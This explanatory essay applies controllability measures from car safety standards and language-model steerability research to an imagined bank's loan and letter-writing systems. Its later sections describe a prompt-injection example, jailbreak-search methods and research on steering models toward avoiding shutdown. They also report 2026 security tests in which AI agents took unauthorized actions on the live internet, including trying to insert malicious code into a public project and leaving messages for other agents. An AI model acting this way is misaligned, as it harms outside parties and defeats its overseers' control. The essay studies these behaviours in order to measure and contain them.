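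Injected faults aren't enough for such an agent either, because the link and the servers were all working at 11:50. The tester would have to add trials in which the task gives the agent a reason to continue, such as a deadline or a nearly finished job. She should also check that the supervisor can block payments at the gateway and that the agent can't access that block. The gateway would then stop the payouts even if the agent ignored the message. An agent that can also send e-mails or change customer records would need a similar block for each of those tools.

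## Controllability as what a driver can manage

A scripted test of the loan system's stop switch leaves out the supervisor who has to press it. Car engineers start with the person. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, rates a fault by the share of people who would still avoid harm when it happens:

| Class | Share expected to avoid harm |
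|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone |
| C1 | 99% or more |
| C2 | 90% or more, but less than 99% |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% boundary from an annex to the standard. The percentages cover drivers and other people in traffic, such as a pedestrian who can step back onto the sidewalk. Each controllability class applies to one fault in one situation, so a car has no overall class. Nearly every driver will cope if the power steering fails in a parking lot, but far fewer will cope if it fails in a fast bend.

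### From a class to a safety level

Engineers combine the class with two other ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often people are in the situation in question. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the part. If none of the ratings is 0, adding up the three numbers gives the same result as the table:

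| S + E + C | Required level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D (strictest) |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

Suppose a fault that can turn the steering wheel at highway speed is rated S3 and E4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could cope, the fault is C3 and the part needs level D. *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) gives the hardware limit for level D as less than one failure in 100 million operating hours. If the manufacturer can show that 99% of drivers would cope, level B is enough. The evidence about drivers is important because it can spare the manufacturer a lot of engineering.

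According to *Agonising over ASILs* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018), the standard gives little help with that evidence. Ellims and Monkhouse are engineers who had to rate the faults of their own company's product, electric motors that fit inside car wheels. They also warn against "salami slicing", in which a manufacturer divides a situation into ever narrower ones. Driving on a highway is common, but driving on a wet highway at night past a cyclist is rare, so its exposure rating is lower. The manufacturer can lower the ASIL this way without improving the car, much as the bank can raise its log score by shortening the list of required events.

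### Twenty drivers

The customary test comes from a European code of practice for driver assistance systems. The tester recruits ordinary drivers, doesn't tell them what is coming, triggers the event and records whether each of them avoids a crash. If all 20 do, the system passes. By the zero-failure bound, 19 successes without a failure would demonstrate a share of 85% at 95% confidence, and the code rounds this up to 20. Higher shares quickly become expensive:

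| Share to demonstrate | Drivers needed, all successful | Chance of passing if 99% of all drivers can cope |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20 | 82% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

The code accepts 20 successes for C2, although C2 requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the system and the test demonstrates only about 85%. A system that 89% of drivers can control belongs in C3 but has nearly a one-in-ten chance of passing the C2 test. Proving C1 statistically takes too much effort, according to the code, and Weitzel reports that manufacturers commonly rely on expert judgment to separate C1 from C2. C1 therefore tends to have the weakest statistical support, even though it lowers the safety level most.

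The result also depends on who takes part. ISO 26262 assumes a driver in good condition, which excludes anyone who is drunk or half asleep. This is defensible for a standard on faulty electronics, since a manufacturer can't design for every driver's condition. But the 85% then applies only to fit drivers, and the share who can keep control will be lower among drivers on the road at two in the morning.

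### A test of Tesla's Autopilot

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driver assistance system can also misjudge the road while working exactly as specified. Weitzel argues that the same test should be feasible for such cases, because the driver faces the same problem either way. Wiggerich used the test on a 2021 version of Tesla's Autopilot in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and intervene when necessary, even if the car gives no warning.

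Wiggerich works at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. He recruited 39 drivers who had never used such a system and had them follow another car around a test track for about half an hour. Twenty used Autopilot and 19 drove the same Tesla by hand. Then the car in front, traveling at 60 km/h, swerved aside about one second before it would have hit a stationary dummy target. Autopilot couldn't avoid the target without the driver's help. The test had three criteria, and failing any of them meant failing the test:

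| Criterion | With Autopilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hits the target | 3 of 20 did: fail | 0 of 19 did: pass |
| Mean of the drivers' shortest times to collision is above 1 second | 1.26 s: pass | 3.79 s: pass |
| Observer in the car rates no reaction as dangerous | 20% dangerous: fail | None dangerous: pass |

The second criterion is poor because it relies on an average. Half of the Autopilot drivers came within one second of a collision, but the group still passed because the other drivers raised the average. A limit on the share of drivers who come that close would have caught this.

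It was right to withhold a pass, because with three collisions among 20 drivers, the true share who would avoid the target could be as low as about 66%, at 95% confidence. Autopilot's contribution to the collisions is less clear. The difference in collisions between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), though the differences in time to collision and in the observer's ratings were. The experimenters also set Autopilot to its shortest following distance, while the other group chose their own distance, so some of the Autopilot drivers may simply have had less room. The observer, who sat in the passenger seat, also knew which drivers were using Autopilot.

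The bank could run a similar test with its supervisors. It would start a bad run of approvals in a copy of the loan system on an ordinary working day, then count how many supervisors stop it before an agreed number of loans has gone out. A bank with only six supervisors can't test 20, but it can test all six several times. The result would then apply to those six people but not to their replacements.

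### Reflexes and decisions

Ellims and Monkhouse needed fewer test drivers because they asked why people can cope with a fault. If one of the wheel motors they studied fails, the car pulls to one side, much as it does in a gust of wind, and drivers correct for this before they have time to think. In the 89 test runs, reaction times were mostly within the half second typical of a reflex. Earlier research on steering faults and crosswinds had found that drivers tolerate such a disturbance if the car turns by no more than about 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h.

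An engineer can therefore limit how hard a faulty motor may pull, and a tester can check the limit with instruments. This turns a requirement on drivers into a requirement on the motor, which is much easier to verify. It works only where drivers already have a suitable reflex. Ellims and Monkhouse cite braking reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and report that one of them needed at least a second to understand another car's flashing emergency stop signal the first time they saw one. People have no reflex for a column of suspicious loan approvals either, so the bank can't use this method.

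### How long a takeover takes

At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film while the car drives, but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. The natural measure is the takeover time, from the request to the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, some of them on Level 2 systems. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

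The standard deviation describes how much the averages differ from one another, so the spread among individual drivers is wider. Takeover times are also skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. If nine drivers take two seconds and the tenth takes twelve, the mean is three seconds. A seven-second warning is more than twice that mean but still too short for the tenth driver.

Several of the influences that Zhang and colleagues measured matter to anyone who wants to set a threshold:

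- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average.
- Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months gets no such practice.
- The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency.

Takeover time depends on urgency as well as ability. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. A manufacturer could shorten its average takeover time by warning drivers later, which would make the car more dangerous. Almost all the studies also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

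A driver can also intervene before being in control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and report that drivers are usually counted as having intervened once they turn the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or press the brake pedal by more than 10%. A startled driver can do that without knowing what is ahead. In the experiments they compare, researchers recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times from these warnings, Liang and colleagues found that drivers took 2.65 seconds to intervene and had 6 seconds left, on average, so most of the recommended warning time is for what drivers do after they first intervene.

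A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This makes sense given how much drivers vary, but it depends on an accurate prediction. If the car classified a drowsy driver as alert, it would give too little warning to someone who needs extra time.

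### What the regulations require

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins to stop automatically, but only after a fixed minimum of ten seconds unless there is a severe failure. Ten seconds is longer than nearly all of the averages that Zhang and colleagues collected. The automatic stop does the same job as the loan system's payment gateway. It is at least as important as the ten-second minimum because it covers drivers who take much longer than average to respond.

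Newer rules depend less on such numbers. On June 24, 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

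This seems a reasonable response to the takeover research, which found no single warning time that suits every driver and situation. But it also lets two manufacturers each make a convincing case with different measures, which leaves a buyer with no common figure for comparing the two cars.

### California's disengagement reports

California did have a common figure, but it didn't help much. For about a decade, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their disengagements and miles driven every year. A disengagement was a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Newspapers ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

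Test drivers take over for many reasons, often just to be careful, and each company decided for itself which takeovers counted as "required". Google said in its first report that its drivers switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, and that it used a simulator to help judge which of these events were related to safety. It reported 341 events over about 14 months. In mid-2018, Apple began to report only "important" disengagements, and its figure went from at least one per mile to about one every 2,000 miles. Most of that drop probably came from the change in method.

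A shared definition would have fixed only part of the problem, because one company might test on empty suburban roads and another in the center of San Francisco. The count also gave companies a bad incentive, since the easiest way to improve it was to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

The disengagement count was an almost backwards measure of controllability. Every disengagement by a test driver is a case in which a person took control of the car. The count left out the dangerous cases, in which the driver should have taken over and didn't. At best, it measured how often the technology needed human intervention. The bank would make the same mistake if it judged the loan system's controllability by how rarely the supervisor presses the stop switch.

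In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the annual count with reports on more specific events, including system failures that affect the driving, cars that get stuck on the road, and hard braking. These events are easier to define, and some of them leave evidence outside the company. A stuck car, for example, usually has witnesses in the traffic behind it.

### Meaningful human control

All of these measures concern whether a person can intervene. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), ask what kind of control would make it fair to hold somebody responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to rule out a soldier who merely presses "approve" whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

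- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A car that slows down near a school because children may run into the road meets this condition in that respect.
- *Tracing*: at least one person in the system's design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

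Neither condition requires anyone to hold the wheel. An engineer who understands a driverless car's limits and answers for them can satisfy tracing while the passenger sleeps. A driver who is holding the wheel can still fail to satisfy it if she doesn't know that the car can't detect stationary obstacles.

Tracing links controllability to accountability. Suppose a car gives its driver two seconds' warning before a crash, and tests show that only 30% of drivers can react in that time. A driver who fails to react has done no worse than most people would have, and blaming her excuses the company that chose the two-second warning. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, takes a related view of the 2026 rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and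 that regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who supervise such systems.

A controllability test can therefore be evidence about who is responsible, but it doesn't settle the question. In Wiggerich's study, 17 of the 20 Autopilot drivers avoided the target, so the other three can't claim that avoiding it was impossible. But they had first used the system half an hour earlier, and nobody had shown them this limit, so a court might reasonably divide the blame.

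### Scoring the tracing condition

Simeon Calvert, one of Liang's co-authors, and other researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn tracing into a score. They use a cascade of questions about a person and an automated driving system, which go roughly like this:

1. How far does anyone exert operational control?
2. How far is a human involved in that control?
3. How well can this person understand the system and interact with it?
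4. How well does this person understand their moral responsibility for what the system does?

Experts grade each item. This approach has an advantage over takeover time because it includes what the driver knows, and a fast reaction helps little if the driver misunderstands the car. However, the grades are ordinal judgments, so the result depends on who gives them and how the researchers combine them.

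Suppose raters grade one of the Autopilot drivers on an invented scale from 0 to 5. They give her 2 for operational control, 5 for involvement, 1 for understanding the system and 4 for understanding her responsibility. Her lowest grade is more informative than her acceptable-looking average of 3, because a driver who doesn't know when to intervene can't make up for it by being present and conscientious.

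The answer to the fourth question is also easy to manipulate. Wiggerich's Autopilot drivers read an excerpt from the user manual stating that they were fully responsible for driving safely. A manufacturer can add such a sentence at no cost, and it may raise a driver's grade for understanding her responsibility, but it doesn't give her more time to brake.

Tracing needs only one suitable person, so it makes sense to grade several people separately. At the bank, raters could grade the supervisor, the head of the risk department and the supplier's lead engineer. If the supervisor gets a 1 for understanding the model and the engineer gets a 5, the bank should not name the supervisor in its contract as the person who answers for the model's errors. It could train her until her grade improves or make the supplier answer for the errors.

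## Controllability as the range of outputs a user can reach

A clerk can't make the loan system offer a customer half the sum, because no setting produces a partial offer, and better training for the supervisor wouldn't change that. In control theory, a system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. A car in an empty parking lot meets this definition. It can't roll sideways, but a driver can go back and forth until it stands in any spot, facing any direction. A train doesn't meet it, because the throttle and brake only move it along the track.

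The *reachable set* contains every output that the inputs can produce from one starting point x₀:

R(x₀) = { y : some allowed input leads from x₀ to the output y }

A system is controllable over a set of desired outputs if R(x₀) includes all of them for every x₀. In the loan system, staff can only get an application approved or passed to a clerk, so a tester can determine the reachable set from the design.

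Controllability is harder to measure if the bank also uses a language model to write the letters that explain refusals. A clerk types an instruction, called a prompt, and the model generates a letter one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The clerk may want the letter shorter, plainer or more formal, and the bank wants to know which of these letters the clerk can get the model to produce.

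### Why exact reachability is too strict

Nobody can list the reachable set of a language model, because there are too many prompts to try. Falcon-7b, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible prompts of ten tokens. Full controllability would require that each possible text, including gibberish, have a prompt that produces it, which is more than any bank needs.

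A continuous scale is another obstacle. If a program scores formality from 0 to 1 and the clerk asks for exactly one third, the model may be unable to produce a text with that score. A model that writes in tokens can produce only countably many texts, but there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, so nearly all exact scores cannot be reached. Researchers therefore limit the inputs, allow a tolerance around the target, or require success only for a certain share of targets and starting points.

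### Ten tokens to change the next word

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) defined a measure with a limited input. Take a data set of pairs (x₀, y), each consisting of a starting text and a desired output. A model is *k-ε controllable* on this data set if

Pr( y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ) ≤ ε,

where Rᵏ(x₀) is the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can produce. In words, a short prompt exists for all but a share ε of the pairs.

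The researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and chose a target token to come next. A search algorithm then looked for a prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's first choice. It tried prompts of one to three tokens, then of four, six, eight and ten. These are the results for Falcon-7b:

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 tokens | ε |
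|---|---|---|
| The one that really comes next in the article | 97.16% | 0.03 |
| One of the 75 that the model rates most likely | 89.39% | 0.11 |
| One drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46.43% | 0.54 |

All three rows use the same model and budget, so a supplier who reports only "k = 10, ε = 0.03" leaves out the most important fact, the choice of targets. Bhargava and colleagues also found that, among the tokens they could reach, unlikely ones didn't need longer prompts than likely ones. A prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. So if a model rarely produces some bad output by itself, that is weak evidence that nobody can make it do so.

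A failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists, so the shares in the table are lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for an output to be unreachable in *self-attention*, the part of a language model in which the tokens' representations exchange information. Part of what the fixed text contributes to the output points away from the desired output. If that part is larger than k × c, where c depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the size of the inputs, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The result covers only one attention layer, though, and a language model stacks many of them with other components in between.

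The experiments also covered only a single token of output. A refusal letter has hundreds.

### What people manage to get

A clerk would probably never think of the prompts that a search algorithm finds. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) therefore separate what a model can produce from what its users get out of it. Let r(best) be the value to a user of the best conceivable output, r(model) the value of the best output the model can produce, and r(user) the value of what the user ends up with:

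r(best) − r(user) = [r(best) − r(model)] + [r(model) − r(user)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose a perfect letter is worth 10 points, the model could write one worth 9, and the clerk gets one worth 5. The producibility gap is then one point and the steerability gap is four. A bigger model might recover the one point, and a better way of giving instructions might recover up to four.

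To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues had ten image generators produce 554 pictures. They showed each picture to a person, who had five attempts to get the same generator to reproduce it. Since the generator had made the picture, failures could not be explained by its being unable to produce it. Other people rated the attempts and found 60% unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the original picture than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A program that reworded the first prompt without knowing the original picture improved the results more than half as much as people did.

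Poor instructions don't seem to explain all of this. In 54% of cases, judges thought a user's first prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the generator made from it. When users chose among suggested pictures instead of rewriting text, performance more than doubled.

Steerability alone is a poor target. A bank that replaced its language model with a single form letter would have a steerability gap of zero, because every clerk would get the best letter the system could produce.

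### Estimating the range from samples

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a free toolkit from researchers at Apple and two universities, use random samples of ordinary requests. The starting point is the opening of a conversation, the inputs are the user's requests, and a program turns the model's answer into a number. For formality with a tolerance of 0.1, the procedure goes like this:

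1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N = 10 bins of width 0.1.
2. Take one opening and draw m requests at random, such as a story that is 30% formal. Hold a conversation for each, and after every miss tell the model what it was asked for and what it produced.
3. Score the answers. The estimated reachable set consists of all values within 0.1 of a score that came up.
4. Repeat this for k openings, and keep only the values that are in all k sets. These form the estimated controllable set.

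The number of requests follows from the zero-failure bound, extended to several bins. If each of N bins comes up with probability p or more, the chance that m requests miss at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below an accepted risk δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and never fewer than N. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, m is 104.

The openings work similarly. Cheng and colleagues want values that at least a share 1 − α of all openings can reach. A value that falls short of this survives k openings with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, which leads to

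k ≥ log(ε × δ′) / log(1 − α).

Here ε limits the share of the final set that may be included by mistake, and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence overall, the formulas give about 62 openings with 201 requests each, or roughly 12,500 conversations. Each opening needs more than 104 requests because the risks of error in the 62 estimates add up.

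The guarantee assumes only that the measured value has a limited range and that the tester draws openings and requests independently from distributions fixed in advance. The tester doesn't need to know how the model works internally. To check the guarantee on one model, Cheng and colleagues repeated the estimate for a single opening 200 times. The prescribed 104 requests gave the guaranteed confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

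"Unreachable" has a weaker meaning here than in Bhargava and colleagues' work. If a value is missing from the estimate, the sampled requests produce it less than 5% of the time, but a cleverer prompt might still produce it. This definition is arguably better for a clerk with a queue of letters.

The 5% threshold is too high for fine scales, however. In another task, Cheng and colleagues requested sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, to within 0.1, which makes 80 bins. If the requests cover this range evenly, even a model that obeyed every one would produce outputs in each bin only 1.25% of the time, so the guarantee would apply to none of the bins. A tester using a fine scale has to lower p and run many more conversations.

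### What the toolkit found

Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models on four writing tasks. The table gives the share of the requested range that was controllable after five turns, when the first request included five worked examples:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Not all | All | All |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
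| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Not all | All | Not all |

No model did best throughout, and a buyer could not have predicted Qwen3-4B's 7% score from its perfect scores elsewhere. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even number when asked for one, so its average accuracy was high, but it wasn't controllable because there were too many openings from which a user could not reach one of the two answers. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality.

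Among versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), the controllable range of formality grew with size. But even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model that ignored the request and answered at random. The study included no frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly*, so the figures are weak evidence about the products that a bank could buy in late 2026. The method should still work on those products, since a tester only has to send requests and score the answers.

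A wide range of reachable outputs doesn't mean that users get what they ask for. Two of the image generators that Cheng and colleagues tested produced every level of color saturation, yet the correlation between the requested and the actual level was below 0.1. Similarly, a radio whose volume knob sets a random volume can reach every volume but isn't controllable. Cheng and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, calling saturation "not controllable" in the main text but these two generators "theoretically controllable" in the appendix. They sensibly also report the average distance between request and result, and a contract should limit that distance too.

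### Missing the target and changing something else

A letter can also miss the clerk's request in more than one way. It may not be as plain as she asked, or it may be plain enough but suddenly chummy. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate these errors. They describe a text as a point whose coordinates are scores between 0 and 1, for example for reading difficulty and formality. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested one and ẑ the one the model writes. The *steering error* is the distance between the last two:

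steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

They then split the vector z* − ẑ into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (length of the part along the request) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (length of the part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the change the user requested. Orthogonality measures side effects, relative to the change the model made. The ideal value for both is zero.

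Suppose a refusal letter scores 0.8 for reading difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The clerk asks for a much easier letter and doesn't mention formality, so the target is (0.2, 0.7). One model returns a letter at (0.4, 0.4), and another returns one at (0.56, 0.7).

| | Letter at (0.4, 0.4) | Letter at (0.56, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Miscalibration | 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60 |
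| Orthogonality | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60 | 0 |

The steering errors are equal, but the clerk can probably fix the second letter by asking for an even easier one. If she does that with the first, it may become even less formal. Chang and colleagues describe orthogonality as the proportion of the movement that is a side effect. Strictly, it is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change, so when it is 0.6, as in this example, the useful part is 0.8, not 0.4.

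The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each, and it also scored text length and variety of vocabulary. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for results picked at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the best of all the models tested. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were nearly as strong as those of smaller models. Llama 3.3 also did worse when a request went against the usual pattern, such as harder to read but less formal (0.535), than when it followed the pattern (0.404). The bank's clerks want plain but formal letters, which also goes against the pattern.

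In a simpler test with two attributes, extra training reduced a smaller model's steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, but average orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The training also closed the gap in side effects between usual and unusual requests, as Chang and colleagues note, but mostly because side effects on the usual requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on the unusual requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

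Before this training, the model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases. Unchanged text has no side effects, so if a contract limited only side effects, a supplier could meet it with a model that never changes the text.

*RealControlBench* (2026) extends the idea from style to ability by testing whether a model steered toward a certain behavior can still reason, follow instructions and use tools safely. It reports that existing steering methods often fail to produce the intended behavior and can substantially reduce performance on the underlying task.

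### What a requirement writer gains

These measures make the parties fill in details that "the letters shall be controllable" leaves open:

| Detail | k-ε controllability | *GenCtrl* | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input budget | k tokens | A number of turns | One request |
| Tolerance | None, the token must match | γ, here 0.1 | The distance itself is the result |
| How often it must work | For a share 1 − ε of pairs | From a share 1 − α of openings | Mean or median over all requests |

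The contract should also name the kind of input. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, edits to a model's parameters, and interventions in its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while generating text. A clerk can only write prompts, so a range the supplier reached by editing parameters is of no use to her.

The bank could write: "A clerk who starts from any of the bank's refusal letters and makes at most three requests gets a letter within 0.1 of the requested reading difficulty, with formality changed by no more than 0.1, in at least 95% of cases." By the zero-failure bound, 59 randomly drawn cases without a failure support this at 95% confidence. Allowing one failure raises the number to 93. Either test needs far fewer than 12,500 conversations because it tests one success rate and doesn't map the whole range.

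The result still depends on where the 59 cases come from. If the tester draws them from last month's requests, and only 4% were for plainer letters, the product can meet the 95% threshold while failing every request for a plainer letter. Chang and colleagues avoid this by sampling goals evenly, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones, but then the score no longer predicts how often an ordinary clerk will be satisfied. The bank could ask for the success rate of each type of request. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't transfer to a new choice of openings, requests or scoring program, and the same caution applies to the bank's figure.

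The choice of attributes matters at least as much. Cheng and colleagues score formality with a trained model, while Chang and colleagues use a formula based on how often the parts of speech occur, so a letter can be formal by one measure and casual by the other. Neither method measures whether the letter is true, so a letter with exactly the requested difficulty and formality has a steering error of zero even if it gives the customer the wrong reason for the refusal.

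### When the wrong person steers

The bank wants some letters to be unreachable. Suppose the clerk pastes the customer's application into the prompt, and the customer has added a line telling the model to write that the bank has approved the loan. A model that follows written instructions more readily is more likely to produce that letter.

Some tools for measuring controllability can also be used to attack models. To find their longer prompts, Bhargava and colleagues used a search algorithm that other researchers had developed to create *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) shows that the geometry of a model's internal representations can predict whether an attempt to steer the model will succeed, and warns that this also helps people who want to induce harmful behavior.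 *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark that maps the limits of control at several levels of detail, gives a similar warning.

Steering for a good purpose can also weaken a model's defenses. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) describes attempts to make models refuse fewer harmless requests by changing their activations. It reports that the models' general abilities hardly changed, but all of them became easier to jailbreak.

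*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a short addition to the prompt shifts a model toward or away from behavior such as avoiding shutdown. It distinguishes authorized from unauthorized steerability and hypothesizes that the gap between the two stays small. A small gap would be a particular problem for models with published parameters, because anyone who downloads one has the same means of steering it as its developer.

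The bank should measure both kinds and report them separately. A product is dangerous if clerks get the letter they want in 95% of cases and outsiders succeed in 40%. It is only annoying if clerks succeed in 60% of cases and outsiders in 5%, yet the gap is 55 percentage points for both products.

The supplier can prove that a clerk can get a certain letter by showing one prompt that produces it, but to prove that an outsider can't get a forbidden letter, it would have to rule out every prompt. A failed search doesn't do this, and neither does *GenCtrl* with a threshold of 5%, since an attacker may need only one success in a thousand attempts. It is safer to put the limit outside the model, as the payment gateway does for the stop switch. Before a letter goes out, a separate program can compare the decision in it with the decision in the loan record and hold the letter back if they differ.

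## Out-of-scope actions and late disclosure by AI agents in 2026

A program that checks each letter against the loan record guards against an error the bank foresaw, but an AI agent with internet access can make errors that nobody foresaw. In the summer of 2026, agents in several security tests took out-of-scope actions (actions their operators had not authorized) against people and companies outside the tests. The incident reports contain enough counts and dates to try out the measures on real cases.

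### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times, using agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

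The share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action is

10 / 122 = 8.2%,

with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The number of actions per run is

19 / 122 = 0.16.

The figure of 0.16 is the average number of actions per run, not the share of runs that went wrong, which is about 8%. The bank would use the share of runs to estimate how often somebody has to step in, and actions per run to estimate how much there is to clean up afterwards.

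The number of actions also depends on how the tester divides up what happened. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI could have reached a much higher total by counting every message to a maintainer separately, or a much lower one by counting the whole effort as one action. The number of affected runs would have been the same either way, so it is the better basis for a contract.

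The overall 8.2% also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often, and each model's share had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. A requirement should therefore apply to one version of one model.

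The intervals assume that the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows, though it's hard to say by how much.

### From the test to ordinary use

AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope, but some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. AISI says the public can't buy the models in this configuration. It also says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests and can't yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

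So 8.2% is not an estimate for an agent at the bank. The test shows that such behavior can occur without anyone asking for it, which is enough to refute a supplier who says it never happens. The rate in ordinary use may not be negligible, either. Even if it were a thousand times lower, an agent that handled a million applications a year would go out of scope about 82 times.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found three in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one run in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times as high.

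Much of the gap probably comes from differences in opportunity. Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access and reached real systems only because of a misconfiguration. A run doesn't test whether an agent will stay within scope if the agent has no way to leave it. The rate should therefore be calculated only over runs where the agent could have gone out of scope. If only 30 of the 141,006 runs met that condition, the rate would be 10%. Car engineers avoid this confusion by rating exposure separately from controllability, and a requirement on agents should do the same.

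### Who authorized what

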